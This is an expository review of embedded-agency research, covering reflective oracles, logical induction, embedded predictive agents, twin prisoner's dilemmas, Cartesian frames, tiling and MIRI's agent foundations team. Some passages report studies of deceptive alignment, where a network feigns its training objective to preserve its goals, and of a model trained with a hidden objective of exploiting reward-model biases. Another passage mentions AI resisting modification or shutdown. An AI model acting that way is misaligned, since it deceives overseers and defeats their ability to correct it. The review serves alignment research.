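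Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and the oracle answers yes with probability *t*. The program outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − *t*. If this probability were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make it 0. If this probability were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make it 1. The only consistent value of *t* is ½, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle is consistent in this way about all programs at once, including those that consult it.

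A year later, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered a Bayesian agent whose list contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. They proved that a program with access to the oracle can also carry out the agent's best policy, if a computer can approximate the agent's prior weights from below. The list therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, unlike AIXI's list.

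Players with a grain of truth learn to predict one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, concludes that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a machine could approach their answers through successive guesses.

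This solves the part of the world-models problem that comes from self-reference, but only for players with unlimited computing power. Even within this subproblem, the solution does not yet apply to agents smaller than their world.

There was also no progress on decision theory. A Nash equilibrium treats the other players' strategies as fixed, and the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. Two identical agents could therefore predict each other perfectly and still both defect.

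The result doesn't apply to successors, because the players never change their goals or build new agents. It is slightly more relevant to subsystems. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle, but they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. The parts of a mind might then learn to predict one another, but this would not align them, because parts with opposed goals can be in equilibrium while they work against each other.

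### Logical induction

Unlike players with a reflective oracle, the reasoners in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) can run out of time to think. The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A ticket for a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

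The agent that gave a 60% chance to each of two statements, exactly one of which was true, lost 20 cents to a bookmaker. If a new pair like this appeared every day and the prices never changed, a trader could make $100 in 500 days, and the profit would keep growing without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore learn to price such pairs so that the two prices add up to about $1. A single mispriced pair doesn't violate the criterion, because the profit from it is limited.

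Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet the criterion, though their algorithm is far too slow to use. The reasoner's probabilities settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a list of provable statements follows a pattern that is easy to generate, the reasoner assigns them high probability long before it could prove each one. If certain distant digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of a ticket for "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. For a ticket on a statement like "the price of this ticket today is below 50 cents", the price approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle gives the contrary program a probability of ½.

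These guarantees concern only the long run. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense, and the reasoner would still meet the criterion.

Logical induction also made some progress on delegation. Roughly, one theorem shows that if a logical inductor learned that its later self would give a statement a probability above 70%, it would give that statement about 70% or more now. A reasoner that relies on proof can't trust its later self in this way because of the Löbian obstacle. But the later self in the theorem is the same algorithm run for longer, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a successor with a new design. It also doesn't cover goals.

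In 2017 Garrabrant described two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical induction. The first is that an agent gets no feedback about actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses the market to estimate what each bill would pay. If the market's estimates are $5 for the $5 bill and nothing for the $10 bill, the agent takes the $5. The market cancels all bets about what the $10 would have paid, so a trader with a better estimate can't profit from the error, and the logical induction criterion doesn't force the market to correct it. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of spurious counterfactuals, in which an agent's low estimate of an action can prevent the feedback that would have corrected the estimate.

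The second obstacle arises in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega decides whether to ask for the $100 by looking at a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. Before working out the digit, the agent would benefit from committing to pay. Once it has worked out the digit and found that it has to pay, the market's prices already reflect the digit. An updateless agent would go back to its prior, but a logical inductor has only its early prices, which may be almost arbitrary. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem logical updatelessness and list it among the major open problems in decision theory.

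Soares and Fallenstein suggested that a theory of counterfactuals would need a theory of logical uncertainty. They may be right, but logical induction is a good theory of logical uncertainty by most standards, and it doesn't provide a theory of counterfactuals.

### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) offers the strongest candidate for a single solution to two of the subproblems. It extends the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of their worlds. Alexander Meulemans wrote it with colleagues, most of them at Google, including Hutter, who invented AIXI.

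AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment. The new agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe, meaning a program that produces both the agent's actions and what the agent sees. The agent therefore predicts its own next action in the same way as it predicts the weather, and each action it takes is evidence about which universe it is in. To decide what to do, it predicts what it would see next after a possible action:

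$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h,a)\;\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and *e* is what it would see next. Each λ is a possible universe, and *w* is the weight the agent gives it. A dualistic agent would use nearly the same formula, but its weights would depend only on *h*. The new agent also updates its weights on *a*, as if it had just learned that it would take that action.

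Predicting one's own actions is not enough to make this difference. Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps these beliefs separate behaves just like a dualistic one.

The agent has a grain of truth only if its list includes the universe that contains it. Joint AIXI, the repair that Wyeth and Hutter examined, fails this condition because its own behaviour is harder to compute than anything on its list. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways, one of which uses reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues also used reflective oracles that year to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth about its own policy.

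The other uses a new imaginary device, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single predictor, which averages over all the programs that can consult the device. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such a device exists, though they don't know whether there is only one. Its advantage is that it ignores programs that run forever without producing any output. A reflective oracle assigns these programs an arbitrary output, which then affects the agent's predictions. The new device's drawbacks are that all the agents must share one prior and can look only a limited number of steps ahead at any given time.

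### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The new agent's behaviour differs most clearly from a dualistic agent's when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A dualistic agent assigns the same probability *p* to its twin cooperating, whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so defecting is always better by 1.

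Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability α that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise the other player is a stranger who cooperates with probability *p*. If the agent cooperates, a copy does too, and if it defects, so does a copy. The two actions are therefore worth:

$$\text{cooperate: }\;2\,[\alpha+(1-\alpha)p]\qquad\qquad\text{defect: }\;1+2(1-\alpha)p$$

Cooperating is worth 2α − 1 more than defecting, so the agent should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy, however likely it thinks strangers are to cooperate. For example, if α is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

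The agents don't need to know from the start that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play endlessly and care only about the payoff in the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. If α is low at first, both defect, but each matching move is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the chance that a randomly chosen strategy would have defected in every round so far. The probability that both players have always defected is *m* if they are copies, because they share one strategy, and *m*² if they are strangers, because their strategies were chosen independently. The odds in favour of a copy therefore rise from α : (1 − α) to α : (1 − α)*m*.

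Suppose α starts at 20%, with these made-up values for *m*:

| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

After three rounds both agents switch to cooperating and continue from then on, but this outcome depends on the prior. If 40% of the prior weight belonged to strategies that always defect, *m* could never fall below 0.4, so the probability of a copy would never rise above 38% and the agents would defect forever.

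Meulemans and colleagues argue that a good prior should favour copies, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing one with two different agents. If a typical agent takes 100 bits to describe, a copy gets about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of any particular other agent. But there may be about 2¹⁰⁰ other agents with descriptions of that length, so together they can weigh about as much as the copy, which weakens the argument. Meulemans and colleagues did prove that a prior based on program length links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment, whatever programming language the prior uses. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the link is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

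### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single round of this game is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. An agent may believe that its own action is linked to the actions of others.

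Their main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. It requires each player to have a grain of truth and to give every possible history nonzero probability. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the players are, with probability greater than 1 − ε, in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their predictions may be off by up to ε.

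An equilibrium also requires beliefs about actions that nobody takes. If an agent and its twin are both certain to cooperate, the probability that the twin defects given that the agent defects is 0/0, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues handle this by starting with a small uncertainty and letting it shrink. Suppose both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Given that the agent defects, its twin defects with probability ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. The agent therefore gets 1 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates.

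But suppose the leftover probability, ε, is instead assigned to the agent defecting while its twin cooperates. Then the agent would get 3 by defecting, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. As ε shrinks, both assumptions fit the twins' actual behavior equally well.

To choose between such assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, which includes a fixed account of how the other agents would differ if one agent acted differently. The account might come from a researcher who gives all the agents the same parameters, or from evolution, which makes relatives similar. If all the agents start with the same prior, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium for some such account. Demski and Garrabrant place the question of what else should change along with an agent's choice under decision theory, and the definition of embedded equilibrium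 takes the answer as an input.

The agent's world-model doesn't determine its decision theory either. An agent with the same beliefs about universes could follow causal decision theory by updating its weights only on what it sees, not on the action it is considering. It would then assign the same probability to its twin cooperating whatever it did itself, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory instead, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it resembles how current AI models make predictions. They set aside theories that evaluate whole policies because these are hard to formalize in their setting. Their choice has drawbacks, since evidential decision theory also recommends paying in XOR blackmail and refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging.

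An agent doesn't have to be embedded to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe a dualistic agent that thinks its environment might copy its moves. It learns to cooperate under the same condition on α as the embedded agent. Its belief is false, because the other player makes its own choices, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts it. In games where agents must learn their payoffs from experience, the subjective embedded equilibria are mathematically equivalent to the subjective version of Nash equilibria. The embedded agent has a better reason to cooperate, but a dualistic agent can reach the same behaviour.

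### Good predictions and bad choices

When agents have to learn their payoffs, subjective equilibrium rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in any environment, every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might always take the $5 because it believes that taking the $10 would be a disaster. It never takes the $10, so all its predictions come true. Garrabrant found the same gap in feedback with logical inductors, although the mathematics is quite different.

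Embedded agents may be especially prone to this mistake. Like a dualistic agent, an embedded agent can wrongly believe that an action has terrible effects, but it can also believe that merely wanting to take the action is a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

The usual remedy is for the agent to explore. Some methods of exploration guarantee that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the long run, but they may also lead the agent to disable itself. An agent that does so still meets the guarantee, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

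A further theorem shows that an agent can correctly predict its own bad choices and go on making them, even when the truth is on its list of hypotheses. Self-AIXI plans one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its model of itself predicts. Its designers had hoped that the model would gradually absorb each improvement, so that the agent would eventually plan as well as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a case in which this never happens, and an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead can fail in the same way. Letting the number of steps grow over time solves this problem, but the agent's plans are still only as good as its beliefs about actions it hasn't tried.

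### What the construction leaves out

Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem how an embedded agent can safely change its own decision algorithm or goals. According to an appendix to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theory of embedded intelligence should cover all computable policies and environments, and every universe that results from combining them. It should also include the agent itself among the policies it covers. The appendix explicitly leaves out cases where the agent or the environment rewrites the agent's policy, which excludes most of robust delegation.

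The agent also remains far bigger than any real one and can't run on a computer. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and they don't know how quickly the benefits would disappear. They also acknowledge that agents who share an oracle start with a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers were worked out in advance to suit all of them. Agents that meet for the first time wouldn't have this advantage.

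The construction doesn't address subsystem alignment and may make it harder. AIXI's list can already include the manipulators in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. The new list is longer, and the oracle is meant to let it include agents as powerful as the predictor. One reader of Christiano's argument suggested that a predictor that knows it is part of a universe might be harder to fool, but nobody has proved this for these agents.

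### From competence to a world-model

The results so far concern what better predictions imply for an agent's choices. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues studied the reverse question. They proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

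To see how, suppose we want to know how likely a robot thinks it is that pushing a door will open it. We offer the robot a choice between two goals, each requiring it to push the door 100 times. It achieves the first goal if the door opens at most *r* times, and the second if it opens more than *r* times. A competent robot picks whichever goal is likelier. If it prefers the second goal when *r* is 69 but the first when *r* is 70, its choices imply that the door opens about 70% of the time. We can repeat this for every action and result. Longer goals give more precise estimates. An agent that pursues only immediate results may have no model of these probabilities.

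This result is closer to a reduction than anything else in this field, because it shows that competent choice includes a model of the world. But the proof assumes a dualistic agent in an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. It also assumes that the chance of a result depends only on the state and the action, which is false in Newcomb's problem, where the chance of finding money in box B depends on how the agent makes decisions. The proof takes each goal as given, so an outsider learns what the agent expects but not what a system with its own goals would want.

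A similar theorem for embedded agents might show that competence at every goal requires an accurate model of the whole world. Emmy can't hold such a model, so she couldn't be competent at every goal, and a theory of embedded agency would have to explain which goals she should give up on.

### Which subproblems have moved together

| Pair of subproblems | Joint progress |
|---|---|
| World-models and decision theory | One construction covers parts of both, but its designers chose the decision rule separately |
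| World-models and delegation | Logical inductors trust their own later beliefs |
| Decision theory and delegation | Some updateless agents have no reason to modify themselves |
| World-models and subsystem alignment | None, and longer lists of hypotheses may admit more manipulators |
| Decision theory and subsystem alignment | None |
| Delegation and subsystem alignment | None |

Progress on world-models and progress on decision theory have been the most closely linked, but solving one has not solved the other. Agents with a reflective oracle can predict one another accurately, yet twins still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperate only because their designers added evidential decision theory. Work on another subproblem has helped with delegation in two cases, and in both the successor is the same agent at a later time, with the same goals.

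The lack of transfer to the other pairs is weaker evidence than the number of results suggests, because the methods behind those results are so similar. Reflective oracles, logical induction and the reflective universal inductor all rely on finding a set of predictions that stays correct when the world contains the predictor. Such a method was more likely to help with self-reference than with goals. Infra-Bayesianism uses different mathematics but has also mainly advanced the same pair, which makes the pattern somewhat more convincing.

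The gaps may also reflect how precisely people have stated each problem. The grain of truth problem has an exact definition, so researchers could tell when they had solved it. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means for a successor to want what its maker wants, or for a search to return no program with harmful goals. Without such definitions, no theorem about prediction could count as a solution to either, even if it contained the key idea.

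## Whether later research followed the four-way division

The topics researchers took up after 2018 give some indirect evidence about the division, since people can work on a problem before anyone has defined it exactly. Researchers should be able to study one subproblem and ignore the rest if the four are separable, but anyone who gets far with one should keep running into the others if they share an underlying difficulty.

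### Learned optimization without embeddedness

In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, including Garrabrant, published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They restated the hardest part of subsystem alignment in terms of machine learning, where training is the search and a neural network is the program it finds. Designers may give the training process an objective that doesn't match what they want, which the paper calls a failure of outer alignment. Or training may produce a network that pursues an objective other than the training objective, which the paper calls a failure of inner alignment. Someone working on inner alignment can take the training objective as given and leave the question of what people want to others.

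Learned optimization has since become a field of its own, and researchers can run experiments on it without a theory of embeddedness. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had other researchers look for it. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. After they trained it to exploit some of these biases, it also exploited others it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

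Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and it failed, although a single failure might be bad luck. That team was in much the same position as someone who can only run the program that prints ones and watch its output.

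None of the teams needed a theory of counterfactuals or of worlds larger than the agent, so this part of subsystem alignment can be studied separately. But the hidden objective was to exploit errors in a proxy, an instance of Goodhart's law, so the experiment concerns robust delegation as much as subsystem alignment. Marks and colleagues also planted the objective themselves, so their result shows that auditors can sometimes find such an objective but doesn't show that training tends to produce one.

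The 2019 paper's theory of deception also involves the other subproblems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network has a reason to pretend to pursue the training objective only if it cares about what happens after training changes its parameters, understands that training is selecting it, and expects the threat of modification to end. Such a network reasons about itself as part of a larger process and tries to pass its goals on to its later versions. Its designers can treat it as an isolated program, but the network itself has to solve a problem of robust delegation.

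### Agents smaller than their world

Reinforcement-learning researchers took up part of the embedded world-models problem as the big world hypothesis, the name Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave it in 2024. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the view that the world is too large and complex for designers to anticipate how an agent's design might need to change.

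A small agent may therefore do best if it never stops learning. Suppose a town's weather alternates forever between 100 wet days and 100 dry days. An agent that can remember only one bit can't count the days. It is right half the time if it settles on a single forecast, but 99% of the time if it stores today's weather and predicts the same for tomorrow, because it is then wrong only when the season changes. An agent with enough memory to count the days could follow one fixed rule and be right every day.

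Researchers often study such agents by capping their memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) criticizes these caps as potentially ad hoc and an obstacle to making agents larger. It represents the agent as an automaton (a simple machine that follows fixed rules) simulated inside a universal computer. The world limits such an agent, however large the agent is. The paper sets the agent the goal of "interactivity", a measure of how well it keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions, and describes a learning algorithm for this goal.

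The paper also proves that the simulated automaton is equivalent to an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states, where the agent sees only part of the current state, and the state and the agent's action together determine the odds of what happens next. This description is dualistic, so researchers studying continual learning can replace an agent inside its world with an agent outside a world that is too big for it.

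This theorem is better evidence that the subproblems are separate than the existence of a research community, because it shows which features of embeddedness matter for a particular task. But it covers only part of the subproblem. An agent that learns new predictions forever may still be unable to handle an ontological crisis, and the equivalence does not show how an agent should reason about a copy of itself.

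*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* comes closer to self-reference, since the agent has to manage its own thinking. The paper considers agents that control how often they make a decision, and suggests that future agents could have richer choices about computation. But choosing how much to think also takes computation. Suppose careful thought about a move takes 100 units of computation and is useful for only one move in ten. If checking whether to think takes 5 units, the agent uses 10 × 5 + 100 = 150 units on ten moves, instead of the 1,000 it would use by thinking carefully about every move. If the check takes 90 units, the agent uses 10 × 90 + 100 = 1,000 and saves nothing. The paper therefore advises that these choices should take much less computation than the agent's ordinary decisions. Designers can apply this advice without knowing how an agent could model itself completely.

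### Garrabrant's return to the boundary

Garrabrant's own later paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), starts from the boundary between an agent and its environment, which none of the four headings covers as a separate topic.

A Cartesian frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule for which world results from each combination. For example, a thermostat might have four options:

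| Option | Cold day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | Heating on, cold day | Heating on, warm day |
| Never heat | Heating off, cold day | Heating off, warm day |
| Heat only if cold | Heating on, cold day | Heating off, warm day |
| Heat only if warm | Heating off, cold day | Heating on, warm day |

An agent controls a property of the world if one of its options guarantees the property and another rules it out, so the thermostat controls whether the heating is on. An agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches one of them when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. The thermostat can observe whether the day is cold. For instance, "heat only if cold" matches "always heat" on cold days and "never heat" on warm ones.

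These definitions imply that no agent can both control and observe the same property. If the thermostat could observe whether its heating was on, it would have an option that matched "never heat" whenever the heating was on and "always heat" whenever it was off, so the heating would be off whenever it was on. Kosoy found the same paradox in self-prediction, but here it follows from where somebody drew the boundary.

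The boundary between agent and environment can also move. Suppose someone in the house can open a window. If the thermostat is the agent, the window belongs to the environment, but if the whole household is the agent, opening the window is one of its options. The set of possible worlds is the same in both cases. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a frame as a dualistic division of a world in which the agent is still embedded, and uses frames to model worlds with several optimizers.

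The framework is therefore relevant to several of the subproblems. What an agent can control matters for decision theory, what it can observe matters for world-models, and how a larger agent relates to its parts matters for subsystem alignment. But a frame lists the agent's options and their results from the start. The agent in the five-and-ten problem doesn't know what would result from the option it won't take, so it would need to solve its problem before it could write down the frame.

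### Time without a causal graph

Garrabrant's next framework, presented in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), starts from time. It describes a set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors, just as each square on a chessboard is a combination of a row and a column. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

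Suppose we have a record of bits from the two ends of a noisy telephone line, but don't know which end was the sender. Call the bits *X* and *Y*. They occur together this often:

| | *Y* = 1 | *Y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1 | 72% | 8% |
| *X* = 0 | 2% | 18% |

The usual approach represents causes as arrows in a graph. With only these two variables, an arrow from *X* to *Y* fits the table as well as an arrow from *Y* to *X*. Garrabrant's approach also uses variables that can be calculated from the record, such as *D*, which indicates whether the two bits differ.

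1. When *X* is 1, the bits differ in 8 cases out of 80, and when *X* is 0 they differ in 2 out of 20. Both rates are 10%, so *X* gives no information about *D*. Unless this is a coincidence, *X* and *D* have no factors in common.
2. *Y* and *D* together determine *X*. For example, if *Y* is 1 and the bits differ, *X* must be 0. So every factor in the history of *X* is in the history of *Y* or of *D*.
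3. None of them is in the history of *D*, so they must all be in the history of *Y*.
4. The bits differ in about 3% of cases when *Y* is 1 and about 31% when *Y* is 0. *Y* is therefore not independent of *D*, and its history includes at least one factor that *X* lacks.

*X* therefore comes first, so it was at the sender's end of the line. Garrabrant proved that two variables have no factors in common exactly when they are independent under every set of probabilities for the factors. One table can only suggest that two variables share no factors, since variables that do share one may happen to look independent for particular probabilities.

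This result matters for both world-models and decision theory, because an agent has to learn what comes before what and then work out what its choice can change. Garrabrant helped draw up the four headings, and within three years he was developing tools that don't fit under any of them. This is a reason to doubt that a solution has to start from those headings. The subproblems could still be distinct, since better tools for describing agents and time might help with several separate problems, as algebra does. Neither framework has solved any of the four subproblems.

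### Trust as a test of decision theories

Demski kept working on a question that links robust delegation to decision theory. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other when given the chance. An agent that trusts its own later versions in this sense is a tiling agent.

This gives a way to test a theory of choice, which is suspect if an agent that follows it would want to follow a different one. Causal decision theory fails the test in Newcomb's problem. Before Omega makes its prediction, a causal agent can see that rewriting its code to take only box B would cause Omega to fill the box, so causal decision theory implies that the agent should adopt a different theory.

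*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) used the same test before the 2018 series. In one of its examples, a blackmailer uses an agent's original code to predict whether the agent would pay, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. An agent using causal decision theory sees no benefit in the rewrite, because it assumes that the version the blackmailer examines will choose independently of what it does now. Under a better theory, the agent would recognize that both versions make the same choice, so a blackmailer who read the original code would foresee the rewrite and not threaten the agent. The paper shows that causal decision theory won't even recommend switching to another theory that would accept the rewrite. The test can therefore expose a bad theory, but an agent that starts with one can't rely on self-modification to reach a good one.

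Demski and colleagues see the same relation elsewhere, including between people and AIs. If people could justifiably trust an AI, they wouldn't later wish they had built it differently. If an AI trusted people in this sense, it wouldn't try to influence them when they come to modify it or shut it down. Such non-interference is a central part of corrigibility.

Their first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent thinks every action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to Emmy's situation, because she can change her brain on purpose but can also damage it accidentally, for example by climbing a ladder.

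The link between choice and self-trust is mathematical, so it is better evidence than where people happened to work, but it covers only part of delegation. In a funding proposal written for December 2024, Demski said he could imagine researchers solving tiling for agents with logical uncertainty without learning much about when humans can trust AI, because this version of the problem assumes the AI's values are already fully specified. He planned to extend the work to people who are unsure of their own values, to groups who disagree, and to agents whose concepts differ. He also thought infra-Bayesianism might help to design quantilizer-like agents that build successors of the same kind. By early 2026 he was placing most of his hope in Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which he thought might allow definitions of agency and corrigibility that survive a change of world-model.

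Demski's programme therefore started with two of the subproblems and has since added a third. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also combined world-models with decision theory, and research on natural abstractions began from Wentworth's view that all four subproblems depend on the same missing theory. Researchers who tried to build general theories have tended to work across more than one subproblem, while those who ran experiments have mostly been able to stay within one.

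### Where an AI system ends

Engineers face a practical version of the boundary question. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a PhD student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, argues that established safety engineering methods run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to advanced AI, and that these are the problems of agent foundations.

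A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its author begins by drawing a system boundary, which separates the parts the designer is responsible for from the environment. A boundary that is too small leaves out risks the designer should have dealt with, while one that is too large makes the designer responsible for risks nobody can control. The author also states the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For a self-driving car, the brakes and software would be inside the boundary and other drivers outside it, and the conditions might be motorways in daylight.

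The boundary is harder to draw around an AI agent. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev (2026) lists parts that may make up a current agent, including a model, the software around it, a record of past interactions, and a router that picks which model to use next. He names "Embedded Agency" among the few theoretical works on what the agent's self consists of, and says researchers are running few experiments on the question. A safety case that covers only the model may miss a danger from the stored record. An agent that can write new software for itself or hand tasks to other agents may also change its boundary after the engineer has drawn it, along with the conditions that the safety case assumed.

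This use of agent foundations doesn't follow the four headings, because an engineer who draws the boundary has to decide at the same time what counts as the agent's parts, its successors and its world. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* likewise applies the general idea of embeddedness to language models, and it expresses doubt that anyone can give strong safety assurances for systems not designed for formal verification. But problems may share a starting point and still need different solutions. For example, an engineer who knew exactly where an AI agent's boundary lay would still have to find out what goals the agent had.

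### Money, language models and MIRI's team

Researchers also choose topics for reasons unrelated to how the problems are connected. MIRI, for example, said in its January 2024 strategy update that it had focused on agent foundations from 2013 but put its main effort in 2017–2020 into more engineering-heavy research. So when Demski and Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, published their division in 2018, most of MIRI's effort had already moved away from agent foundations. MIRI lost hope in the engineering-heavy work in late 2020 and kept the agent foundations team at the same size.

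In June 2024 the team left. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic" that this kind of research would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. A MIRI employee commented that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, another employee called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency.

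A shortage of money doesn't explain MIRI's decision. MIRI (2024) reported that it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Money was more of a problem for the researchers who left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had spent much of his research time that year on the decision about the team and then on applications. One funder gave him $10,000 but turned down his main request, and a private donor later paid for his work.

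None of MIRI's reasons for ending the team depends on whether the four subproblems are distinct. Research may be too slow because there is one very hard problem or because there are four problems to solve. The end of the team is therefore almost no evidence about whether the subproblems are distinct, although it helps explain why the more theoretical parts of the agenda attracted so few people afterwards.

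The rise of language models explains much of the rest. Researchers who study learned objectives can train a model, hide something in it and count how many teams find it. No comparable experiment exists for the five-and-ten problem or for an agent's trust in a successor it can't predict. So learned optimization would probably have grown faster than the other topics even if all four had a common root.

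The growth of that field is only weak evidence that the subproblems are separable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the field had a 90% chance of becoming independent if they are separable, and a 70% chance if they aren't, because language models would have attracted experimenters anyway. Someone who initially gave separability a 50% probability should then raise it to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

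The evidence on the other side is also thin, because it comes from very few people. Garrabrant worked on both frameworks that don't start from any of the four headings, and in late 2024 Demski knew of nobody else continuing the research on tiling, apart from the students he was about to teach.
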